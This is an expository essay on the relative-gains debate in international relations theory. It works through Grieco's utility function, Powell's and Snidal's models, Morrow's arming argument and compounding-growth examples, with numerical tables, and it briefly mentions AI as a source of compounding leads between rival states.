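# Relative-gains concerns as an obstacle to cooperation when gains compound

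## What relative gains are and how the dispute over them began

In the study of international politics, the relative-gains problem is the possibility that two states reject an agreement that would benefit both, because one would gain more and could later use the difference against the other. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are considering a deal that would give A 25 units of something both want, such as industrial output, and give B 60. Without the deal, neither gains anything. Someone advising a firm in A's position would probably recommend signing, since 25 is better than nothing. A government that may face B in a crisis ten years from now would also have to consider that B would gain 35 more than A.

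Political scientists have argued over A's choice since the 1980s. Neorealists hold that the absence of a world government makes states guard their position relative to others, which limits how far they can cooperate. Neoliberal institutionalists (called neoliberals for short, though the economic programme of that name is unrelated) hold that states mainly pursue their own gains, and that institutions can make cooperation last even without a world government. The dispute matters more when gains compound, meaning that a gain today raises the rate or size of gains tomorrow. A can plan around a lead that stays at 35, but it may be unable to counter one that keeps growing because each gain adds to the next. Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence to produce compounding leads, so a dispute that developed around tariffs and alliances now bears on whether rival states could develop AI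 together.

A state's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal compared with having no deal. Its relative gain is the amount by which its absolute gain exceeds the other party's. If A gains 25 from a deal and B gains 60, B's relative gain is 35. One of the better objections to the neorealist argument depends on measuring absolute gains against having no deal.

### The neoliberal case: the trouble is cheating

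Both camps start from anarchy, which in this literature means that no higher authority can enforce agreements between states, not that there is disorder. Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), observed that states under anarchy have produced arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces. Since anarchy is present in all of these cases, something else must explain why states cooperate in some and not in others.

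Neoliberals used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why cooperation can fail. The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. Steven Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, uses typical numbers for their sentences: one year each if both stay silent, five years each if both talk, and, if only one talks, zero for the talker and ten for the other. Talking is better for each suspect whatever the other does (zero years against one, or five against ten). So both talk and serve five years each, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent.

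States face a similar problem when each wants the other to keep a bargain while breaking its own side. Meeting repeatedly may help them cooperate. Miller calculates that over three rounds, each player serves fifteen years if both always betray and only three if both always stay silent. But if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to stay silent in it. Neither then has a reason to stay silent in the round before, and so on back to the first. The economist Lester Telser identified two conditions that remove this difficulty, which Helen Milner (1992) restated for students of world politics in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*: the series of meetings has no known end, and the parties do not discount the future too heavily.

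Writers in this field call the second of those conditions the shadow of the future, meaning how much the parties value later rounds. They measure it with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit in the next round. Suppose each suspect stays silent until the other talks, and after that always talks. If both stay silent for good, each serves one year per round. A suspect who betrays the other avoids that year now but serves four extra years in every later round. Staying silent is the better choice if δ is at least (temptation − joint cooperation) / (temptation − joint defection). With sentences as negative payoffs, that is (0 + 1) / (0 + 5), or 0.2, so a player who values the next round at least a fifth as much as this one should stay silent.

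Robert Axelrod gave this reasoning its best-known form in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He ran computer tournaments in which strategies played the repeated game against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. James Fearon gives an international example in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), in which two powers leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that the other could shoot back.

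Robert Keohane added institutions to this account in *After Hegemony*, also from 1984. Retaliation works only if a state can tell that its partner has cheated, and Oye thought states could deliberately improve their ability to recognise a breach and respond to it. Keohane argued that international organisations and standing agreements provide much of this improvement. In a later summary that Miller quotes, Keohane and Lisa Martin said that institutions supply information, make deals easier to reach and make commitments more credible. Institutions can help without punishing anybody, as long as they make cheating visible and keep the parties coming back. Oye listed three factors that affect cooperation: the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players, since more players make a bargain harder to strike and to police.

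Oye acknowledged that this approach has a limit. If at least one party prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, repetition and institutions have no common interest to protect. He called this situation Deadlock and repeated the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain. Neorealists in effect replied that Deadlock is much more common than the neoliberals supposed, because many deals that appear to benefit both sides look bad to the side that gains less.

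### "Who will gain more?"

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, had made the basic point in *Theory of International Politics* in 1979, before most of the neoliberal work appeared. He wrote that insecure states have to ask who will gain more, not only whether both will gain. If the gains from a deal split two to one, the state with the larger share may use the excess to damage or destroy the other. Even very large gains for both sides will not get them to cooperate while each fears how the other would use its new strength. This problem can arise without cheating, since a state can keep every promise in the agreement and still become more dangerous to its partner.

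Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), turned this remark into a direct attack on the neoliberals. Keohane had promised to show that the realists' pessimism did not follow from their own assumptions. Grieco answered that Keohane and his colleagues had not adopted those assumptions. He collected passages in which they described states as looking only at their own returns. Arthur Stein, one of these theorists, had conceded that his premise was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". Joanne Gowa had made much the same complaint about Axelrod two years earlier.

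The disagreement began over what anarchy means. The neoliberals thought its main consequence is that no one enforces contracts, so the danger is a broken promise. Grieco argued that it also means no one protects a state from attack. A state must therefore worry about how a partner might use even honestly acquired power, since an ally today may be an enemy later. He concluded that states are "defensive positionalists": their first concern in any relationship is to stop others from gaining ground on them. In his account, they fear falling behind rather than seek to maximise their lead over everyone else. They will therefore stay out of an arrangement, leave it or cut back their part in it when partners are gaining more, even if they are themselves gaining a good deal.

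### The worry as a formula

Grieco wrote this down as a utility function, that is, a rule for turning outcomes into a single number that a state tries to make as large as possible:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. The coefficient k, which he called the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, is the weight the state gives to the difference between W and V. If k is zero, U equals V and the state cares only about its own payoff, as in the neoliberal models.

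The deal between A and B comes from *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), in which the critic Robert Lieshout used it to test the formula. Grieco had not said exactly how U leads to a decision, so Lieshout supplied the rule that A cooperates if U is above zero and refuses if it is below. With V at 25, W at 60 and k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is just enough for A to sign. At k = 0.8, U is 25 − 28, or −3, and A refuses. Setting U to zero gives the threshold, k = V / (W − V), which here is 25/35, or about 0.71. Solving the same equation for W gives the most that A would let B gain in return for its own 25.

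| k | A's utility from the 25/60 deal | Largest gain for B that A would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 14.5 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 0.8 | −3 | 56 |
| 1 | −10 | 50 |
| 2 | −45 | 37.5 |

Under Grieco's formula, a state with k = 1, which cares as much about the gap as about its own gain, still accepts a deal in which its partner gains nearly twice as much. Grieco's prose is stricter, and Lieshout criticized him for the mismatch. If a state declines whenever its partner gains more, A should refuse a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, yet under the formula A accepts when k = 0.7. If A gained 25 and its partner 26, k would have to exceed 25 before A refused. Lieshout concluded that the formula does not capture the realist view. One could as easily conclude that the formula improves on that view, since a theory in which any shortfall kills a deal would have trouble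 explaining most of the treaties in force.

The formula also treats states as less defensive than Grieco's theory does. Grieco said that a state cares more about gaps against it than gaps in its favour, but the formula weighs both equally with a single k. At k = 0.8, B's lead adds 28 to the 60 it receives, making the deal worth 88 to B, and lowers the deal's value to A by the same 28.

B therefore has good reason to pay A to sign, which economists call a side payment. Each unit that B hands to A raises A's gain by one and shrinks the gap by two, so at k = 0.8 it adds 2.6 to A's utility. A transfer of about 1.2 out of B's 60 is enough to lift A from −3 to zero. If the parties can divide the total of 85 however they like, relative gains never block the deal under this formula, because an even split gives each side 42.5 and leaves no gap. So for relative gains to block a deal, there must be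 some further obstacle. Perhaps the gain can't be divided, as with a strategic position or know-how that one side is better able to use, or A does not trust B to keep paying once B is stronger.

Sensitivity to gaps also worsens the problem of cheating, which neoliberals emphasize, even when the bargain is even. In the prisoner's dilemma with Miller's numbers, joint silence gives both players the same sentence, so there is no gap. But a player who betrays a silent partner now gains a lead of ten years as well as freedom, and at k = 0.8 that lead is worth 8. The lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.2 to (8 + 1) / (8 + 5), or about 0.69. The two fears, which the camps treated as rival explanations, reinforce each other because a state that worries about falling behind has more to lose from being cheated and more to gain by cheating.

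### What raises k, and what counts as balanced

The argument now depends on the size of k. Grieco held that k varies from one relationship to another but never falls to zero, even between allies. He expected it to be lowest among states that no longer consider war with one another possible, and to rise as a relationship approaches open hostility. He also expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue affects security more than prosperity, and when a state has been in decline, since a state that is already losing ground will mind losing more. Finally, he expected k to be higher where states can easily turn payoffs into capabilities in the field that the deal covers, and higher still where they can use those capabilities in other fields.

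Later writers use "conversion" to mean this turning of an economic or technical gain into military or bargaining power over a rival. It is the most useful item on Grieco's list because it depends on the good itself rather than on A's situation, as hostility and decline do. It therefore helps predict which deals between the same two states should fail. For example, A and B might cooperate on fisheries but not on jet engines. Grieco set out to test such predictions on the trade codes that Western governments negotiated in the 1970s.

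He also said that states would accept a balanced division of gains, by which he meant one that roughly preserves the distribution of capabilities that existed before the deal. In a sentence from his 1990 book that Milner quotes, he traced strains in international institutions, and sometimes their collapse, to a failure to achieve "a balanced sharing among partners of the gains and costs". A balanced division in this sense need not be equal. Suppose a deal adds 25 units to A's capability and 60 to B's. If both started with 100, A's share of their combined capability drops from 50 per cent to about 44. If A started with 100 and B with 240, B is 2.4 times as strong as A both before and after the deal, so A's relative position has not changed.

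Under the balance condition, A could sign in the second case. Under the utility function with k = 0.8, it would refuse in both, because the function includes only the gap of 35 and not the parties' starting positions. The two halves of the theory therefore conflict, which matters in practice when partners are unequal. An even split of gains between a large state and a small one slowly closes the distance between them, which should alarm the large one under Grieco's condition. Governments must also judge balance from their own perspective, and Milner remarked that scholars had done little work on what decision-makers perceive as balanced or fair.

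### The missing comparison: what happens without a deal

Lieshout's most damaging point is that Grieco's rule for declining a deal ignores what a government expects to happen if it refuses. A government deciding whether to sign compares the deal with that outcome. In Lieshout's example of an alliance, a state may hate that its ally will profit far more from their pact than it will, and still join if the pact is all that saves it from destruction by a third power. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner will still stay out if it prefers its present situation to the deal.

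In the example of A and B, A's choice depends on what each would gain without a deal. A refused at k = 0.8 on the assumption that neither would gain anything. Suppose instead that B could gain 20 anyway, by finding another partner or doing the work alone. Compared with that outcome, the deal is worth 25 to A and only 40 to B. The gap falls to 15, A's utility is 25 − 12 = 13, and A should sign. B still ends up with 60 under the deal and k is still 0.8, but refusing would now deny B only 40. If instead A and B could each gain 10 without the other, the deal is worth 15 to A and 50 to B. The gap is still 35, and A should refuse even at k = 0.7, where it previously signed.

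A defender of Grieco can accept the correction and keep the formula by defining V and W as improvements over the no-deal outcome, the baseline this report uses for absolute and relative gains. But the correction weakens the general claim that anarchy makes unequal deals fail, because the claim's force in each case now depends on whether the state that gains more could get most of its gain elsewhere. Lieshout thought that this and other considerations left room for a good deal more cooperation than Grieco allowed, even for someone who accepts every basic tenet of realism. One of those considerations was large existing differences in capability, which he thought make states less sensitive to gaps in gains.

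### Preferences or circumstances?

By the early 1990s some theorists had begun to suspect that the two camps were not disagreeing about evidence. Neoliberals assumed that states care about their own payoff, and concluded that cooperation was often possible. Neorealists assumed that states also care about the gap between their payoff and others', and concluded that it often wasn't. Each conclusion followed largely from the assumption behind it. Robert Powell pressed this objection hardest, and Miller explains it with a comparison from economics. A monopolist charges more than a firm with many competitors. Economists attribute this to the different markets the firms face, not to a difference in motive, since both maximise profit. Powell wanted to analyse states the same way, holding their aims fixed and varying the dangers around them to see when a rival's gain starts to matter.

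Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, accepted that Grieco's two-term function might be right as the reduced form of some deeper model, meaning a summary of the model's result that leaves out the reasoning behind it. Perhaps A cares only about its own security and wealth, and minds B's extra 35 because B could use it to take some of A's away. Then −k(W − V) summarises that threat, and k will change when the threat does. Powell objected that Grieco appeared to put the term into every state's utility function as a general truth, when it may hold in one model and fail in another.

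Miller, drawing on Wagner, is harsher. He argues that states can divide any good important enough to fight over, and that a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. In that sense all gains are relative, and he concludes that the debate was about nothing. This goes too far for the deal between A and B, because signing creates 85 new units and the two sides are opposed only over how to divide them. Miller is more convincing about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players face the same choices in every round. He points out that once one player can use its winnings to eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod's tournaments gave players no way to turn points into a weapon, and Grieco's formula included the fear of elimination in k without explaining where that fear came from. In 1991, Powell and Duncan Snidal each published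 a model to work out how large it should be.

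## Formal models of when an unequal gain blocks a deal

### Powell: a gap matters when war is cheap

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, began with two states that each seek only to maximize their own total payoff over the whole game. They may first cooperate, and either may later use force. The two stages are linked because the state that gained more from cooperating may have converted that gain into an advantage in fighting.

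The deal that gives A 25 and B 60 illustrates this with simpler numbers than Powell's. A and B each start with 100 units. A moves first and accepts or refuses the deal. If A refuses, both stay at 100. If A accepts, A has 125 and B has 160, and B then decides whether to attack. The winner of a war takes everything both sides have, which is 285 units after the deal, and each side loses c units by fighting. While the two are level at 100, each has an even chance of winning, so attacking would leave either side with 100 − c on average, less than it already has. Suppose B's lead after the deal raises its chance of winning to two in three.

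Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last move, B's choice of whether to attack. B has 160 in peace. If it attacks, it expects two thirds of 285, or 190, minus the cost of the war, c, so it attacks if c is below 30. A can work this out before it signs. If c is 20, A expects a war that would leave it with an average of 95 − 20 = 75, so it refuses the deal and keeps its 100. If c is 40, B would get 150 by attacking, which is less than its 160 in peace, so it doesn't attack. A therefore signs and ends up with 125.

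A's aims do not include B's payoff in either case. But someone who saw A refuse at c = 20 and used Grieco's utility function to explain the refusal would conclude that A's k was above 0.71. After seeing A sign at c = 40, the same observer would put k below 0.71. Only the cost of war has changed, not A's preferences. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Steven Miller mentions another circumstance that can matter in this way, which is whether attack or defence has the advantage.

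Powell's general result has the same form. When the cost of fighting is low enough for force to be a real option, unequal cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. When the cost is too high for that, the same unequal arrangements can last. Much of the disagreement between neorealists and neoliberals can then be treated as special cases of one model, with neorealists describing a world where the cost of fighting is low and neoliberals one where it is high.

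The example also gives conversion a more exact meaning. If p is B's chance of winning after the deal, B attacks whenever c is below 285p − 160. At a chance of three in four, war would have to cost B about 54 to deter it, and at nine in ten about 97. But if B's chance of winning only matches its share of the combined wealth after the deal, 56 per cent, a war would bring it 160 on average before costs. B already has that much, so even a war with a very low cost would not be worth starting. In this game, a lead in wealth is dangerous only if the richer side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the wealth, as it might where a slightly better weapon wins most battles.

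B loses from this too, because at c = 20 the deal with peace is worth 160 to it and no deal is worth 100. B would promise not to attack, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because once the deal is in force B can get 170 by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself not to use its future strength against its partner. A side payment can solve it here if B pays before it has the chance to attack. If B's chance of winning rises evenly with its lead, a transfer of about 6 units to A lowers that chance from 67 to 61 per cent and removes B's incentive to attack. B then keeps 154 and A has 131.

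### Snidal: a stag hunt that turns into a prisoner's dilemma

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, took the opposite route. He allowed states to care about relative gains, as the neorealists wanted, and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. In the usual notation, a state gives a weight r, between 0 and 1, to the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, and the remaining 1 − r to its own payoff alone. The sum simplifies to

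U = own payoff − r × rival's payoff

A state with r = 0 cares only about what it gets, while a state with r = 1 cares only about the gap between its payoff and the other state's. Any game between two states with r = 1 is therefore zero-sum.

This is Grieco's function rescaled. Dividing his formula by 1 + k gives V − [k / (1 + k)] × W, so r equals k / (1 + k). When k is 1, r is one half, and r stays below 1 for any finite k. A refuses the 25/60 deal when r is above 25/60, or about 0.42, which is equivalent to k above about 0.71.

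The stag hunt is a useful test because two states that care only about their own payoffs have no reason to cheat if they trust each other. In Rousseau's original story, two hunters can catch a stag if both keep to their posts, but either can run off after a hare. Suppose each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together and 2 if both chase hares. If only one leaves, he gets 3 and the hunter who stayed gets 1. A hunter who expects his partner to stay should stay as well, since 4 is better than 3. But a hunter who expects his partner to leave does better to leave too, since 2 is better than 1.

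If each hunter subtracts r times the other's payoff from their own, joint cooperation is worth 4 − 4r to each. Deserting a partner who stays is worth 3 − r, because the partner gets only 1. Desertion is better when 3 − r is greater than 4 − 4r, which means r is above 1/3. Mutual cooperation is still better for both than mutual defection as long as r is below 1, so between 1/3 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

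| r | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Lone cooperator | What cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | at least a 50% chance that the partner cooperates |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | at least a 75% chance |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | certainty |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | repeated play, with δ of at least 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | −1.4 | repeated play, with δ of at least 0.78 |
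| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | impossible |

The last column shows that cooperation gets harder gradually as r approaches the threshold. With no concern for relative gains, a hunter should stay if he thinks his partner is at least as likely to stay as to leave. At r = 0.2 the game is still a stag hunt, but he needs to be 75 per cent confident that his partner will stay. When r is above 1/3, no amount of confidence is enough in a single round. Repetition can still sustain cooperation there, for the reasons Axelrod gave, but the players have to value the future more as r rises.

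Snidal concluded that relative gains do impede cooperation between two states, and that they give a good reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. He found the effect much smaller when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with Miller's prison sentences, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.2 when r is zero. It rises as soon as there is any concern for relative gains, reaching 0.6 at r = 1/3. In a stag hunt with the same r, hunters who trust each other completely can still cooperate to catch the stag.

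### More than two states

Snidal's case against the neorealists rests mostly on what happens when there are more than two states. Suppose there are n states, and each cares equally about its position relative to every other. Each state then subtracts r times the average payoff of the other n − 1 from its own payoff. When A makes a deal with B and no one else gains from it, B's payoff is only one part of that average, so the weight A puts on B's payoff drops from r to r / (n − 1).

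With three states, the weight on the partner is r/2, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when r exceeds 2/3. With four, the weight is r/3, and r would have to exceed 1, its maximum. Similarly, A refuses the 25/60 deal if r is above 0.42 with two states, or above 0.83 with three. With four, A signs even if it cares only about its relative position.

States outside the deal explain that last result. Suppose every state has r = 1 and an agreement brings A and B 10 units each. With only two states, the agreement is worth nothing to either, since neither gains on the other. With a third state, C, A gains 10 on C while staying level with B, so the agreement is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 to A, the same to B, and −10 to C. C therefore has a reason to seek agreements of its own, so the wish to get ahead can itself be a reason to cooperate. This fits Snidal's conclusion that when a few states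 matter most, relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation, even though they cannot support the realists' general pessimism.

This assumes that A gives the other states equal weight, which governments rarely do. If 90 per cent of A's concern is about B and the rest is spread over the other states, the weight on B is 0.9r and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.37, barely above the figure for two states. The n in Snidal's argument must therefore include only A and the states it regards as serious rivals. There were well over a hundred states during the Cold War, but for Washington and Moscow n was close to two on most questions of security.

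Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of states. When there are several great powers, alliances shift, so a state that cuts its trade with one of them is unlikely to become safer. He also argued that economic conflict can itself make a threat worse, and that the countries most dangerous to one another were likely to have small relative gains from trade anyway. He predicted that relative-gains concerns would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. That prediction depends on power staying spread among several states, and it is weaker if a government mainly fears a single rival.

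### Refusing an unequal deal in order to get a better one

The stag hunt offers only one way to cooperate, with the division of the stag fixed in advance. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this limitation makes games with two choices for each side poor models of what governments face. An arms or trade treaty can take many forms, and states have to agree on one before anyone can enforce it. So he modelled cooperation in two phases. The parties first bargain over terms, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each may break the terms they chose.

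He found that the shadow of the future affects the two phases in opposite ways. The more states value later rounds, the easier an agreement is to enforce, as the neoliberals had said. But they will also live with its terms for longer, which gives them a reason to hold out for better ones. Snidal had raised this possibility in 1985, though he thought the advantages of a stable arrangement would usually outweigh it.

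A calculation much simpler than Fearon's model shows how strong the incentive to wait can be. Suppose the 25/60 deal would pay those amounts in every round permanently, and A believes it could get an even split of 42.5 each by waiting. If A's discount factor is 0.5, it should take the 25 at once, because it would lose more by waiting even one round than it would gain from the better terms. With a discount factor of 0.9, A would do better to wait up to five rounds without any deal than to sign the unequal one now.

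A has no concern for relative gains in this example. It refuses 25 because it wants 42.5, and it would refuse just as firmly if B were its closest ally. This makes relative-gains concerns very hard to identify in the historical record, because a government that rejects an unequal offer and complains about the terms may fear its partner or may just be haggling. To tell the two apart, we would have to know whether the government would have turned down the same amount for itself if it had no hope of a better offer. Fearon thought some writers had been too quick to connect disputes over terms with the relative-gains argument.

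海老名 (Ebina, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), modelled bargaining between governments that each choose a negotiator and care to some degree about the other side's gain. Whatever the degree of concern, repeated negotiation could reach an outcome that left no joint benefit unused. Governments with a strong concern needed a long series of renegotiations to get there, but had less incentive to reopen the talks. In this model, relative-gains concerns hinder cooperation mainly by delaying that outcome and creating a risk that the parties stop before reaching it.

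### The exchange of 1993

Two years after both models appeared, Grieco answered his two critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He charged that Snidal had built his model on assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

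Snidal stood by his analysis and added a proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains have less effect as the number of states grows, does not depend on the assumptions that had troubled Grieco. Such a proof can show that the result holds across a family of models, but not how many rivals a particular government believes it has. The example in which A gives B 90 per cent of its attention suggests that much of the practical disagreement is about that number.

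Powell replied by discussing what one gains from varying assumptions about preferences and from varying assumptions about constraints. Pressure short of war is an obvious candidate for the sources of sensitivity to relative gains that he was accused of leaving out, since a stronger partner can make demands without attacking. In the earlier game, B has a two-in-three chance of winning and war costs each side 20. After the deal, B holds 160 and could expect 170 from a war, while A holds 125 and could expect 75. B can therefore credibly threaten war, and A would give up as much as 50 to avoid one. If A can make the final offer, it gives B 10, keeps 115 and is still better off than without the deal. If B can make the final offer, it takes the full 50, so A anticipates this and refuses the deal.

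Grieco was partly right, because A can lose from an unequal deal even if no one ever fights. But B's threat is believable only if c, the cost of fighting, is below 30, the same cutoff as before. Above that, B would do worse by fighting than by leaving A alone, so A can ignore the demand. The possibility of such threats also makes A's answer depend on which side has more bargaining power. A fuller account would also include leverage that does not rest on force, such as the power to cut off a supply that A cannot replace. The cost of war would matter much less for that kind of leverage.

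Powell and Snidal both presented their work as contributing to a theory that draws on both realism and neoliberalism and pays attention to context. By this point the disagreement was narrower than it had been in 1988. All three men accepted that relative gains matter under some conditions, but they disagreed about which conditions and how common they were.

### Morrow: the state that gains less can arm

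In the game built on Powell's argument, A does nothing as B grows stronger, though real governments in that position usually buy weapons. According to the Game Theory 101 course page *The Relative Gains Problem*, a state can spend new wealth on things its people want, such as schools and health care, or on military technology. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, objected that the neorealists had overlooked that the state that gains less from trade can spend its own gains on military technology to protect itself.

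Suppose a trade agreement brings A 10 and B 30. B decides how much of its 30 to spend on arms, and A then matches B's new arms one for one to restore the earlier military balance. A should sign if any of its 10 is left.

| Share of its gain that B spends on arms | B's new arms | What A keeps after matching them | What B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 28.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 33% | 10 | 0 | 20 |
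| 50% | 15 | −5 | 15 |

A profits from the agreement unless B spends more than a third of its gain on arms. In general, A can match B's arms spending and still come out ahead as long as the share of its gain that B spends on arms is smaller than A's gain divided by B's. Morrow concluded that a state that does not have to spend its entire gain on the military is better off with trade than without it, and that the division of the gains becomes an obstacle only if states spend a large fraction of them on arms.

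His condition also explains where Snidal's r might come from. If B spends a share s of its gain W on arms, and A matches that spending, A keeps V − s × W. This is Snidal's utility function with s in place of r. A state that cares only about its own consumption, but has to pay for its own defence, will therefore act as if it disliked its rival's gain, and the strength of that apparent dislike will equal the share of the gain that the rival spends on arms. Powell had suspected that Grieco's formula might summarize a deeper model in which states care only about themselves, and this is a simple example of such a model.

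It also suggests that r should be small for ordinary trade. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) puts the world's defence spending in 2018 at roughly $1.8 trillion, about 2 per cent of world output that year. If B put 2 per cent of its gain from an agreement into arms, A would have to refuse only if B gained more than fifty times as much as A did. This average can mislead, however, because a state may spend a much larger share of new income than of existing income on its forces, especially if it is preparing for a particular war.

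### When arming does not rescue the deal

Garfinkel and colleagues examined that possibility in a model where both sides choose how much to arm. Two countries, one richer than the other, first decide whether to trade. Each then divides its income among consumption, saving and arms, knowing the probability that a war will follow. If war comes, their arms determine how they split their combined savings. Otherwise, each keeps its own.

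In such a war both countries compete for the same pool, most of which the larger, richer one put there. The small country has a lower income but can win the same prize, so it spends a larger share of its income on arms and saves a smaller share. The economists describe this as the small country preying on the prudence of the large one. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the small country gains more relative to its size and puts a larger share of the increase into its forces. When the difference in wealth is large enough, the large country does better to refuse trade. In the economists' numerical results, it refuses over a wider range of wealth differences when war is more likely. When the two countries are closer in size, trade remains the best policy for both despite the danger of war.

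The large country in this model can arm as freely as Morrow's A, but under some conditions it still refuses the deal. This agrees with Grieco's informal balance condition, under which a powerful state should be concerned about a deal that lets a weaker one catch up. It differs from the common view that relative gains are a concern for weak states.

Trade itself can also make arming more attractive. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) modelled states that dispute the ownership of a resource such as land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade makes them arm so much more heavily that the added security costs exceed the ordinary gains from trade, and one or all of them would be better off without trade. This can happen even when the gains are divided equally. Free trade is still always an equilibrium in the model, and in some cases each state prefers to trade whatever the other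 does, although both would be better off if neither traded. In a different model by some of the same economists, trade between two large adversaries more often reduces their arming, because arming affects the prices at which they trade.

These results limit Morrow's conclusion. He is right that an unequal gain need not endanger the side that gains less, provided that side can respond, but how much the response costs depends on what the partner does with its gain and on what the two might fight over.

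### Conversion, the number of rivals and the option to arm

Powell, Snidal and Morrow each varied a different part of the problem, and their results fit together in a rough condition for signing. A gains V and B gains W. Let s be the share of B's gain that becomes military strength, which measures conversion. Let w be the part of that strength that A has to treat as aimed at itself, which falls as B acquires other rivals to worry about. Let e be the number of units A must spend to offset one unit of B's spending. A profits from the deal if

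V > s × w × e × W

Morrow's example is the case where w and e are both 1. In Snidal's example, r combines s and e, and w is 1 / (n − 1). Under the general condition, A signs the deal that gives it 25 and B 60 if the product of s, w and e is below 0.42.

| Situation | s | w | e | Product | What A keeps of its 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade with a lightly armed partner | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 23.8 |
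| B puts half its gain into arms, and A is its only rival | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| The same, but half of B's effort is aimed at other states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| B puts a fifth of its gain into a weapon that costs A three times as much to offset | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | −11 |

Powell's cost of fighting then determines how much of B's new strength A has to offset. When war costs each side 20 in the earlier game, B attacks only if its chance of winning is above about 63 per cent, so A can stop well short of parity. At a cost of 40, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. B's chance after the deal is only 67 per cent, so A doesn't have to buy any arms. Between states that can destroy each other, the margin should be very wide, and A could tolerate large gaps in most goods. The exception would be a gain that lowered the cost of war for B alone, such as a reliable defence against A's missiles.

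The condition also implies that an even division can leave one side worse off. If A and B each gain 40, but B's gain is know-how and A must spend three units to offset each unit of it that B puts to military use, A loses from the deal if B puts more than a third of its gain to that use.

A will find e the hardest quantity in the condition to judge. Defence budgets give some idea of s, and alliances and deployments some idea of w, but A has to estimate e before it signs, for weapons that B may not have designed yet. Morrow's escape also requires A to notice and counter B's new strength before B can use it. If A cannot do that however much it spends, e is effectively infinite, and even a small gain for B could be reason enough to refuse the deal.

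## Formal models in which today's gain becomes tomorrow's power

The models discussed so far treat a deal as a single event, after which each side decides how to use its gain. When gains compound, a dangerous lead may take decades to appear. Suppose A and B are the same size and would each grow 3 per cent a year alone, but a joint project would raise A's growth to 8 per cent and B's to 6 per cent. After 30 years in the project, B would be 5.7 times its starting size, compared with 2.4 times alone. A would be ten times its starting size, which would make it 1.75 times as large as B. Suppose also that a state can coerce its rival once it is one and a half times as large. The ratio of A's size to B's grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, so A could coerce B from year 22.

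Whether B should join depends partly on what happens if it later leaves. Suppose B leaves in year 21, when A is 1.48 times as large as B, and both return to growing at 3 per cent. The ratio then stays at 1.48, and B is 83 per cent larger than it would have been without the project. Leaving stops the ratio from rising only if A cannot grow faster than 3 per cent without B. If A has learned by then to grow at 8 per cent alone, B's departure slows only B, and A passes the threshold a year later.

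Diffusion, the spread of one party's gains to its rival through copying, trade, publication or theft, can limit A's lead even if B stays. If the gap between them is measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's size to B's, A's faster growth adds the same amount to it every year, here about 0.0187. If diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap each year, the gap stops widening at 0.187, where the amount closed equals the amount added. A is then about 1.2 times B's size. A ratio of 1.5 is a gap of 0.405, so A never reaches it if diffusion closes more than about 4.6 per cent of the gap each year (0.0187 / 0.405).

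| Share of the gap that diffusion closes each year | A's size relative to B's after 30 years | Ratio at which the lead levels off | Year in which A reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | none | 22 |
| 2% | 1.53 | 2.55 | 29 |
| 4% | 1.39 | 1.60 | 50 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.45 | never |
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.21 | never |

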